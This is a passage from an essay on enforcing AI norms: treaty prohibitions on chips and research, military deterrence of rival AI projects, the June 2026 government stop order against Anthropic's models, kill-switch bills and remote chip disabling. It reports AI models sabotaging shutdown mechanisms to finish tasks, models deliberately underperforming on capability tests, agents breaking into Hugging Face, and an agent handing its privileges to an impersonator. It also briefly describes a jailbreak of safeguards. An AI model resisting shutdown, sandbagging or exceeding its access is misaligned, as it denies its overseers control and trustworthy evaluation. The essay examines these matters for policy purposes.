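| Leaving the treaty with one's chips | No country can stockpile chips and then quit | The country that leaves |

The draft's ban on research into better training algorithms does not belong in this table. Such research would undermine the compute threshold, but it would also bring superintelligence closer even if every chip were supervised. Someone who rejects the other prohibitions as harsh means of enforcement could still accept this one as part of the norm.

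The chip limit is the easiest of the supporting prohibitions to defend. It does not affect ordinary people, since sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and owners of larger clusters keep their property and can still use their chips remotely. The training ban depends on the limit, because without it a developer could carry out a forbidden run in any unmarked building. But Scher and colleagues say the limit might become unnecessary once chips can report reliably on their own use, which they expect to take two to five years of development plus time to refit old chips. A treaty should therefore end the limit when that happens.

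The restrictions on sales are harder to defend because they burden people who have broken no rule. A country outside the treaty could still rent monitored chips over the internet, which makes the restriction on AI chips less severe. But the draft also requires authorisation for exports of other advanced chips to such countries, and its definition of "advanced" includes chips found in many ordinary electronic devices. Scher and colleagues say that current AI chips are easy to tell apart from other chips by their memory and specialised circuits, so a narrower rule about AI chips and the machines that make them would probably preserve most of the benefit. Scher and colleagues also intend access to chips to be a reason to join, which makes it even less fair to restrict goods that have little to do with AI.

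Research on scattered training threatens the treaty more directly, because its success could leave inspectors no option but to search homes. Restricting a few specialists now could spare millions of people surveillance later. But the draft forbids teaching, publishing or funding the banned research as well as doing it. Each country would have to punish violations, and international officials could interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. One footnote suggests that countries explore treating deliberate work on superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

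How intrusive this becomes depends on whom officials monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Officials could feasibly interview the companies' researchers, many of whom already work under strict confidentiality rules, but monitoring everyone with basic technical knowledge would be mass surveillance.

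Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to obey the law and suggest that governments begin with funding and publication. This much milder policy could slow research considerably even if some people carried on in secret. But it is hard to reconcile with their claim that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once, which implies that relying on law-abiding researchers isn't enough. If it is enough, at least for some years, the harsher methods of enforcement are not yet necessary.

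The ban on designing more efficient chips has the weakest justification of the five. A chip that does twice as much work would count as two towards the ownership limit, and the treaty would track new chips from the factory. The ban would help mainly against chips already missing from the register, because data centres full of them would be easier to hide if they used less electricity. Meanwhile, hospitals and other lawful users of AI would keep paying for wasted power. The ban on new ways to make chips is more defensible, since a cheap method could let someone build an untracked factory.

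A country that leaves the treaty must give a year's notice and allow its large clusters to be removed or permanently disabled. This prevents a government from collecting chips under the treaty's protection and then racing ahead. States would know this condition before joining, so it isn't unfair to them in the way the export rules are unfair to outsiders. But the draft also claims a right to use force against countries that have left or never joined.

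Scher and colleagues accept that tracking chips and monitoring researchers could help an authoritarian government. They reply that, without a treaty, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. This risk is a reason to prefer their treaty to an unregulated race, but not to a version without the ban on efficient chips or the broad export rule.

### Force between states

Police can close an unlawful data centre in their own country. Between countries, the draft permits "Protective Actions" if sanctions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council fail, or if there is no time for them. These actions include sabotage by hackers, seizure of chips and military strikes. A country needs credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, and its action must be necessary and proportionate. It must state its aim publicly and stop when the danger is over. It may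 not take territory or overthrow a government.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Scher and colleagues work, had already defended this kind of enforcement in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023). He called for a worldwide ban on large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such runs.

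Critics accused him of advocating violence. In a later addendum he replied that all law rests on force. People who defy a law go to prison, and guards may shoot those who try to escape. A treaty may lead to sanctions that starve families, or to war. He thought that anyone who proposes a law or treaty should be honest about these consequences, and that critics were punishing him for doing so.

He is right that the possibility of force does not by itself discredit a norm. A tax evader who resisted arrest with a gun might be shot, but hardly anyone thinks that supporters of income tax are calling for that. The treaty against nuclear proliferation is also backed by the possibility of force. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, and point out that such precedents show only that states can act this way, not that it works.

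But a court can check whether police were right to arrest a tax evader, and the evader cannot start a war. If a training ban can work only when states are ready to bomb those who refuse, its supporters must account for the risk of war when they argue for it. They could avoid this by supporting a ban backed only by sanctions, but they would then have to accept that some countries may ignore it. North Korea left the non-proliferation treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

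Whether a strike is justified depends heavily on its target. Suppose a strike on a nuclear-armed country has a 5 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war that kills a billion people. The expected death toll is 50 million. The strike would have to reduce the probability of human extinction by just over 0.6 percentage points to save as many of the eight billion people now alive. The strike could be worth it if the data centre was about to produce a superintelligence. It would be much harder to defend if it only delayed the project by six months, or if the centre was training a weather model. A strike on a country without nuclear weapons or powerful allies would need a far smaller benefit to pass this test, so the scheme would burden weak countries most.

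In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on threats rather than a treaty. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain control of a superintelligence, so each would sabotage any project that came close. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States could start with spying and covert sabotage, then move on to cyberattacks on power and cooling, and finally strike data centres. To make this less dangerous, they advise states to explain in advance how they would escalate and to build data centres far from cities.

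The scheme works only if states can see what their rivals are doing. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that they may miss a real breakthrough or attack because of a false alarm. METR's work at Anthropic supports this worry. METR needed weeks to establish how fast Anthropic was progressing, even with the company's cooperation, which a foreign spy agency would not have. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that large projects are hard to keep secret and that deterrence does not require perfect information. This is a fair answer about whether states can detect a project, but it is less convincing about whether they can tell when the project becomes dangerous enough to attack.

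The other main objection concerns escalation. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate if attacked, whereas under the proposed scheme a state would have to attack first to stop a rival from acquiring advanced AI. The rival might see the strike as the start of a war, and a state that expected sabotage would have a strong reason to hide or disperse its computers.

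A treaty with inspections could reduce both problems. A threshold in FLOP is much clearer than "close to superintelligence", and the parties would agree in advance not to treat a justified strike as aggression. But countries outside the treaty would not have agreed to this. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen. Training a model is not clearly either of these, and the danger may be years away.

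The draft also lets a state decide for itself whether to strike. The Executive Council reviews the strike, but it initially consists of the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, and acts only by consensus. It therefore could not condemn a strike by either country, order an inspection of a data centre there or find that country in violation unless that country agreed.

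## Powers to shut down AI systems

A state that bombs a foreign data centre decides for itself whether the danger was real. A government that orders a company at home to switch off a model may do the same, unless the law gives someone else a say. Such a stop order is a binding instruction to suspend, withdraw or switch off an AI system or its development. Politicians often speak of a "kill switch", which can mean any of three things:

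- An operator's ability to stop a system. A company that runs a model on its own computers can stop answering requests.
- A duty to keep that ability, for instance by building the controls before the model goes into use.
- An authority's power to order a stop, whether or not the operator agrees.

A government can have the power to order a shutdown that nobody can carry out. A developer that has published a model's parameters, for example, cannot switch off the copies other people have downloaded. The ability to stop a machine can also go unused. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked button beside them. He died ten days later. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses the case to argue that stopping a machine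 takes institutions as well as a switch.

### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards passed risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations that defend computer systems could use it.

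Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House about Fable, according to Digital Today, citing Politico. Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that the safeguards should have blocked (Nolan, 2026). Amazon is also one of Anthropic's top investors (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

An official and a source at Anthropic give different accounts of 12 June in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The official says the administration spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. The source says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and did not explain the threat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials the flaw was limited and specific, according to NDTV's *Inside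 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which relays Reuters.

The written order, an export control, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Americans could lawfully have kept using them, but the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore withdrew both models from everyone, and Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

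The administration justified the order on national security grounds. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that it feared hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. Nolan adds that officials were reportedly worried about unauthorised Chinese access. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials complain that Anthropic did not take the matter seriously and failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity. Perez notes that the government neither published the directive nor stated its legal basis.

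Anthropic complied but objected the same evening, in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It made four main points:

- The letter gave no specific details of the security concern.
- The technique was narrow. It essentially asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and in the demonstration Anthropic had seen, it found a few minor vulnerabilities that people already knew about.
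- Other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass.
- No safeguard in the industry is perfect, so the same standard applied to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

Anthropic later tested the one case in which Fable had shown how to exploit a flaw, and wrote that every model it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product, but the government had the chance to publish contrary evidence and, Perez reports, disclosed no specific finding.

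Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its position applies the separation view to a real dispute, because the company accepted that a dangerous model should not be on sale but rejected the way the government had enforced that norm.

The models came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos to "certain trusted partners", but its letter left the restrictions on Fable unchanged, according to Fortune (2026). Bove puts the number at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after about eighteen days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique described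 in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

### A rule about foreigners that stopped everyone

The rule as stated already fitted its purpose badly. An American criminal could have misused Fable as easily as a foreign one, while the rule shut out a Canadian engineer repairing a hospital's software. Enforcement then made the rule much broader. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown, but one happened. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the blackout "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers.

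The breadth may have been deliberate. If the source at Anthropic is right about the call at 1 p.m., officials had wanted both models taken down altogether. Export law gave them a rule about foreigners, and because nobody could apply that rule precisely, they got the full shutdown they had asked for. Someone judging a stop order should therefore consider whom it will stop in practice as well as its wording.

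Anthropic could have kept serving its American users only by checking users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* draws this lesson and tells developers to evaluate whether they need such checks. But hundreds of millions of people would then have to prove their citizenship to use a chatbot, so a shutdown that spares more people can require more surveillance of everyone.

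Restricting the model's behavior for all users would have avoided both problems. The new classifier eventually did this, but it took more than two weeks to arrive. A cruder filter might have worked for the first few days, though it would have blocked a good deal of ordinary programming.

Muhammad Amir goes further in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, arguing that governments can no longer stop AI and should control its most dangerous uses instead. He cites Anthropic's claim that rival systems had the same weakness. If that is true, withdrawing Fable achieved little. But this is an objection to stopping one of several comparable models. If a single company has a uniquely dangerous model, the June case suggests that a government can have it taken offline within five hours.

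### What a stop involves

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, asks four questions about any stop:

- Technical affordances: what can anyone stop, at what point, how fast, and with what side effects?
- Interruption authority: who may stop it, and over whose objection?
- Epistemic triggers: what evidence is enough?
- Epistemic standing: whose knowledge counts in deciding that the evidence is good?

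In June, only the question about technical affordances was easy to answer, because Anthropic could cut off access. The parties disagreed about the evidence and about who should make the final decision on the model's safety.

Perez takes many of his examples from older machines, and they show that stopping is not always safe. If operators suddenly cut the power to a chemical plant, pressure and heat may cause the explosion they feared. In 2013 the engine of a parked freight train carrying crude oil caught fire above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and firefighters shut it down as the railway's instructions directed. The engine had been supplying the air brakes, which slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town and killed forty-seven people. An AI agent that halts halfway through a job may likewise leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, which someone has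 to close one by one.

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately coded 1,400 incidents. He then excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

| Outcome | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No stop: the legal or institutional authority was missing | 506 | 41.7% |
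| No stop: someone could have stopped it but did not | 340 | 28.0% |
| No stop: the technology was missing | 126 | 10.4% |
| A company or other private body withdrew the system | 76 | 6.3% |
| An agency or government ordered a stop | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 | 3.4% |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 | 2.8% |
| A technical cutoff worked in real time | 32 | 2.6% |

Nobody stopped the system in 972 cases, or about 80 per cent. Perez concludes that for most harms the obstacle is law and not engineering.

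The 80 per cent figure is not the chance that a harmful system will keep running, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a quick stop that prevented any harm is unlikely to make the news. Perez also did not count withdrawals that came after the harm was complete. For example, a shopping mall took its security robots out of service within days after one ran into a child in 2016, but Perez recorded the case as having no stop.

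His finding about missing legal authority is less secure. The two models agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60 per cent of cases, and there is no figure for their agreement on whether law or technology was lacking. Perez also treated deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by convention, though he says a reader could reasonably classify many of them as technical. He rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

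The pattern reverses for agentic systems, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision and worry lawmakers most. Perez found 35 cases in which such a system could in principle be stopped but something needed to stop it was missing. Technology was the missing element in 30 of them. But 23 of those 30 were vehicles and robots, and only six were software agents, so the study provides little evidence of how often anyone could stop a powerful agent on the internet.

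Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found binding stop requirements in seven: the EU's AI Act, a California law on AI transparency, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and one Vietnamese law. Only three of the seven concern a system in operation. Korea lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. Vietnam lets its agencies require a suspension after a serious incident. The EU requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but gives no public authority the right to press it. Its power to have models withdrawn concerns only their presence on the market. None of the seven fully specifies how to coordinate a stop or when a system may resume.

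The count leaves out laws that were not written for AI, such as the one the June directive was based on. A country with no law on stopping AI systems may therefore still have considerable power to stop them, but without rules suited to that purpose.

### Bills that would require a switch

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His main objection was to the content of the norm, not to shutdown as a means of enforcement. He said the bill picked out models by cost and size and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

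SB 1047 also shows how requiring a shutdown switch can restrict what developers may publish. Nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public, so requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy would amount to banning them from publishing parameters. The final bill avoided this by covering only the models and copies that the developer controlled. A legislature that wanted the wider duty would also have to defend the ban on publication.

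Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Lieu's office (*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. Digital Policy Alert lists the bill as under deliberation, and Perez wrote on 4 October that Congress had enacted no regime for stopping AI.

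The bill would give stop orders a clear legal basis and allow throttling as a milder alternative to a shutdown. But "can cause catastrophic harm" describes a system's capability, not the likelihood of harm. An official could say this of almost any model that is very good at finding flaws in software. If that is all the test requires, it would allow another order like the one in June on equally weak evidence. Businesses that build on a model would also have to plan for losing access to it, a concern raised in TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026).

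Semafor mentions a more basic difficulty, which is that a clever model may resist being switched off, for instance by copying itself elsewhere or disabling the switch. Perez reviews the experiments on this. In over 100,000 trials of thirteen models, Schlatter and colleagues found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was among their standing instructions. The situations were artificial, though, and in a test built from realistic, harmless tasks, models resisted shutdown about 16 per cent of the time.

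A model can only produce output, however, and an ordinary program has to act on it. Perez infers that a reliable shutdown must target that program, by cancelling its passwords, closing its accounts or cutting its connection. A duty to keep an off switch should therefore require controls that the model cannot reach. The controls should also check who is giving the order. In one documented case, an agent deleted its own files and handed over its privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

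### Disabling chips from a distance

If a developer cannot or will not stop a model, a government might want to switch off the chips it runs on. In May 2025, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make manufacturers add technology to detect smuggled chips. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* quotes a press report that the bill left open the possibility of remote kill switches.

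NVIDIA replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that hackers who learned to operate a built-in switch could disable chips in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar or self-driving cars. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device with built-in access for the American government, in which researchers soon found serious flaws. It also argues that such switches would destroy trust in American technology. NVIDIA had a commercial reason to say so, since China's internet regulator had just summoned it to explain whether its H20 chips had back doors, according to PC Gamer.

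Supporters of chip controls can answer part of this. Nvidia objects most strongly to secret back doors, but a government could require a switch that every buyer knows about. It could also apply the requirement only to chips for large data centres, exempting those for scanners and cars. The switch also doesn't have to rely on a remote command. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which Perez cites, James Petrie proposes chips that work only while they hold a valid licence.

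These answers still leave a single point of failure. Someone would have to issue the licences, and a mistake, stolen signing keys or a political quarrel could stop every chip that needed one. The switch would also stop everything a chip was doing, including work for customers who had nothing to do with the dangerous model. Cutting off one account at a cloud provider would usually do less damage. Disabling chips is easier to defend as a last resort, for example against a model that has copied itself to a data centre whose owner refuses to act.

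### Conditions for a legitimate stop order

A stop order is somewhat like an order grounding an aircraft. In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration barred the Boeing 737 MAX from flying. Perez uses this and other orders to show what the rules for AI lack. The 737 MAX order and the events of June together suggest six conditions.

A stop order needs a legal basis that exists before the dispute. The aviation agency acted under a statute that gave it emergency powers. In June the government did not publicly name a statute, and an executive order signed ten days earlier had expressly declined to authorise compulsory approval of new models. Anthropic was also in a quarrel with the government at the time. The Department of Defense had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance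 or autonomous warfare. The stop order may have had nothing to do with this quarrel, but outsiders cannot tell unless the government publishes its legal basis and reasons.

A shutdown order also needs evidence that the system adds to the danger. The evidence can be preliminary, since the aviation agency acted before anyone had established why the aircraft crashed. But officials should compare the system with what is already available, because removing one of several equally risky models protects hardly anyone. Someone other than the developer or the official who wants the order should be able to check the evidence. Checking becomes harder as models improve, because some can deliberately do badly on tests of their capabilities.

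Narrowness is a familiar requirement of proportionality. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the American government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked what it called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. By contrast, when the road-safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over their steering software, the cars stayed on the road and received an update that added warnings and restrictions. For AI, a narrow measure might block one kind of request or cancel one agent's passwords.

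The developer must be able to have the order reviewed by someone who did not issue it. In American law, an inspector who finds an imminent danger in a factory cannot close the factory, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to act. The environmental regulator may act alone when a lawsuit is impracticable, but its order lasts sixty days at most. A time limit seems better for AI, because the government then has to justify the order again even if the developer is afraid to sue. Review also has limits, since the government lost in court over the drilling moratorium and then issued a second one to the same effect.

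Compensation for error matters because even a sensible stop order will often be a false alarm. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of causing $5 billion of damage, and stopping it costs its developer and users $100 million. The stop prevents an expected loss of $500 million, so it is worth ordering. But in ten such cases, nine of the models would have done no harm, and innocent people would have lost $900 million for everyone else's protection. It seems fair for the public to bear at least part of this loss. A developer that concealed the danger would have no claim to compensation, though its customers might. Having to pay full compensation every time could make officials too slow to act, so a legislature might cap the payments.

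Finally, the order should state what would end it. Airlines could fly the 737 MAX again once they had made a specified list of corrections, regardless of the date or anyone's goodwill. Anthropic's new classifier dealt directly with the technique that had alarmed the government. But when the models returned, Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models, dedicated research teams and computing power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Each promise may be a good idea, but a company whose main product is offline is in no position to refuse. Without published terms, a government can use a stop order to obtain concessions that have little to do with the danger.

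### What an emergency excuses

If an AI agent is attacking a hospital, officials cannot wait for a hearing. An emergency can relax only the conditions that take time to meet at the moment of danger. Officials may act on weaker evidence, stop more than the dangerous part if they have no time to isolate it, and leave review until afterwards. They may also need a few days to set the terms for resuming.

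An emergency does not excuse shutting down an AI system without a legal basis, because a legislature can create that basis in advance. It does not excuse refusing compensation either, because compensation need not be paid until the emergency is over. Even if the evidence is weak, it should be specific enough for the developer to know what to fix, and the authorities should share it in confidence if publishing it would help attackers.

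Each relaxation should also expire. A law could allow a broad stop for three days on preliminary evidence, then require better evidence and a narrower order. Mowshowitz similarly thinks, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, that the White House needs the power to have a model taken offline and should get some deference if it claims an emergency, but that people must then examine the evidence. He also thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down, though he believes there was no jailbreak.

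By this standard, the order of 12 June might have been defensible for a weekend, given a clear legal basis. The government had a warning from a serious company and could not immediately know how far the technique went. It is much harder to defend denying access for two weeks even to the organisations that used Mythos to protect computer systems. Anthropic had chosen them individually, so there was no need to sort hundreds of millions of strangers.

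To issue a stop order, a government also has to know who should receive it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later. Until then, even a government with all the legal powers it needed would not have known which company to order to stop. For attacks of that kind, the ability of possible victims to cut a connection may matter more than anyone's power to order a shutdown, and using it coerces nobody who has a right to be connected.

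## Whether AI differs from other fields

AI may be less unusual than either side of the debate tends to claim, because orders that grounded aircraft and closed drilling rigs suggest most of the conditions for a legitimate stop order. Some supporters of strict control think AI is too dangerous for the usual limits on enforcement, while some opponents think such control would intrude further into private computing and research than any earlier regulation.

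AI differs in kind from another field if judging the enforcement of AI norms requires a principle that the other field doesn't need. It differs in degree if the same principles apply and only the quantities change, such as the size of the harm or the number of innocent people affected. A large enough difference in degree can still change whether the means of enforcement should limit what the norm requires.

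### Catastrophe and nuclear safeguards

A nuclear war could also kill billions of people and could not be undone. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. Inspectors measure uranium and plutonium, seal containers and install cameras. The agency tries to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly what a state might need for a first bomb, rather than account for every gram. For plutonium, that quantity is 8 kilograms. If that much separated plutonium goes missing, the agency aims to notice within about a month, and other states then have to decide what to do.

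Nuclear inspections failed in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors discovered only after the Gulf War of 1991, because they had been checking the material Iraq declared. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples. More than 140 states have since brought it into force. Inspectors still don't search homes for enriched uranium, because producing enough for a bomb takes a large plant.

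The best argument for treating AI as different in kind is that inspectors might not get a chance to learn from a failure. Nuclear inspectors could learn from their failure in Iraq because Iraq never finished a bomb, and even a state with one bomb can usually be deterred from using it. An AI that had escaped human control might copy itself to many countries within hours, so detecting the escape a month later would be useless.

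An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose twenty groups try to break a ban and inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of catching each one. The chance that at least one escapes detection is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. If each undetected bomb project has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophe, the overall risk of catastrophe is about 1 per cent. If every undetected AI project leads to one, the risk is about 64 per cent, and inspectors would need a 99.95 per cent chance of catching each group to reduce it to 1 per cent.

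The same formula covers both dangers, so they differ in degree. If the pessimists are right, the difference is still enormous, because no inspection system is known to be that reliable. The result depends almost entirely on how likely one undetected violation is to cause a disaster. The nuclear comparison can't establish that likelihood, and it gives no reason to assume the worst.

### Inspections that protect secrets

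AI developers worry that inspectors will learn their trade secrets, and their customers worry about privacy. Chemical companies had the same worries when governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Many chemicals are useful in both weapons and ordinary products, so inspectors have to enter civilian factories. Inspectors carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year in the years before the COVID-19 pandemic.

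A member state can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The inspected state may not refuse, but under rules called managed access it may remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit chemical analysis to testing samples for listed chemicals or their traces, so the inspectors learn nothing else about a company's products. It must allow as much access as it can, taking into account its constitutional rules on property and searches. If it keeps inspectors out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to answer their concern some other way. In the United States, officials need a search warrant if the owner of a site does not consent.

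Similar limits could work for AI. Chips that certified only the size of a training run would resemble the restricted chemical analysis, and METR's access to Anthropic already has such limits.

AI is harder to inspect than chemical weapons in two ways. A test can show whether a sample contains sarin, but no test of a model's parameters can show that the model is safe. Theft is also easier, because someone who copies a model's parameters has the finished product, while someone who steals the recipe for a chemical still needs a factory. Both problems call for more careful managed access, not for a new principle. The Chemical Weapons Convention also offers less reassurance than its text suggests. No state requested a challenge inspection in its first twenty-five years, so nobody knows whether managed access would have satisfied a suspicious government.

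States took a different approach to biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing or keeping germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Governments later spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the inspections would endanger security and business secrets without catching cheats.

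States kept the treaty's broad ban on biological weapons rather than permit a few, and they accepted under-enforcement, as the separation view allows. Supporters of an AI treaty could do the same, but the Soviet programme shows that a state that obeys an unverified ban may fall behind one that cheats. The incentive to cheat is probably stronger for AI, because an advanced model would also make its owner rich.

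### Burdens on people who pose no danger

The proposal to limit private ownership of chips would burden many people to prevent a danger that may not exist. Governments did this on a far larger scale during the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020, about half of the world's people were under orders or advice to stay at home, before officials knew how deadly the virus was.

Public health has a principle for such cases, which James Childress, Ruth Faden and colleagues called least infringement in *Public Health Ethics* (2002). It works much like the necessity step of the proportionality test, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to use force. For example, a health service should prefer giving tuberculosis patients incentives to finish their treatment to locking them up.

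The pandemic showed that institutions can apply this principle even when they know little. Apple and Google designed a system in which phones exchanged random codes and checked for contacts themselves, so no central database recorded who had met whom. In November 2020 the US Supreme Court blocked New York's limits of 10 and 25 people at religious services in the worst-affected areas, noting that the state could have tied the limit to the size of the building. In Israel, the security service was tracking the phones of infected people. The Supreme Court there first demanded legislation to authorize the tracking, and later restricted it mainly to people who did not cooperate with contact tracers.

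Singapore's contact-tracing system showed how a limited measure can spread. The government had told the public that it would use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021 it admitted that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Parliament then limited this use to investigations of serious crimes.

Uncertainty about the dangers of AI may last longer than uncertainty about the pandemic did. Within months, doctors had counted enough infections and deaths to improve their estimates, and governments could relax their rules. A rule against dangerous AI, however, might prevent the event that would show whether the rule was needed. Review dates can help only if something other than a disaster could change the regulator's mind, such as better tests or a proven way of controlling models.

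The burden on innocent people is also harder to justify for AI. Anyone could catch the virus and pass it on without knowing, so each person who stayed at home might otherwise have infected others. Someone who owns one graphics card can't train a frontier model, at least until training methods improve a great deal. The least-infringement principle applies to both, but currently permits less for AI than it did for the virus.

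### A few large suppliers

The structure of the AI industry makes it easier to control without harsh means than drugs or immigration. The United Nations estimates that about 300 million people use illegal drugs in a year. Buyers and sellers both want the trade, so neither reports it, and police have to rely on informants, undercover officers and searches. Immigration officials have to decide the cases of individuals and families. By contrast, a government can learn a lot about frontier AI from a few developers, cloud providers and chip factories.

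This makes AI different from drugs and migration, but not unique. Fairly few companies made the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that were destroying the ozone layer, so under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 governments could phase the gases out by restricting production, without having to inspect every refrigerator.

The ban on CFCs was later broken. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where small factories had been using the gas to make foam. Monitoring stations could detect it from a great distance, and emissions soon fell. A secret training run releases nothing that could be detected this way, so a dispersed AI industry would be harder to monitor than a dispersed CFC industry.

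Concentration therefore makes enforcement less intrusive than drug control, but only for as long as dangerous training needs a large company.

### Governments that use what they regulate

Governments want powerful AI for their armies, spies and offices, so they are not neutral regulators. After the June 2026 directive, for example, Anthropic promised the government more access to its future models. A regulator may be lenient with a company whose model it relies on, or harsh with one that refuses to cooperate. It may also exempt itself. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

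Nuclear power had a similar problem. The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted civilian reactors, regulated their safety and produced material for bombs. Critics said it could not do all of this honestly, and in 1974 Congress split it up and gave safety regulation to a separate commission. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is more openly unequal, since it lets five states keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to others. So neither the conflict of interest nor the response of separating the regulator from the customer is new.

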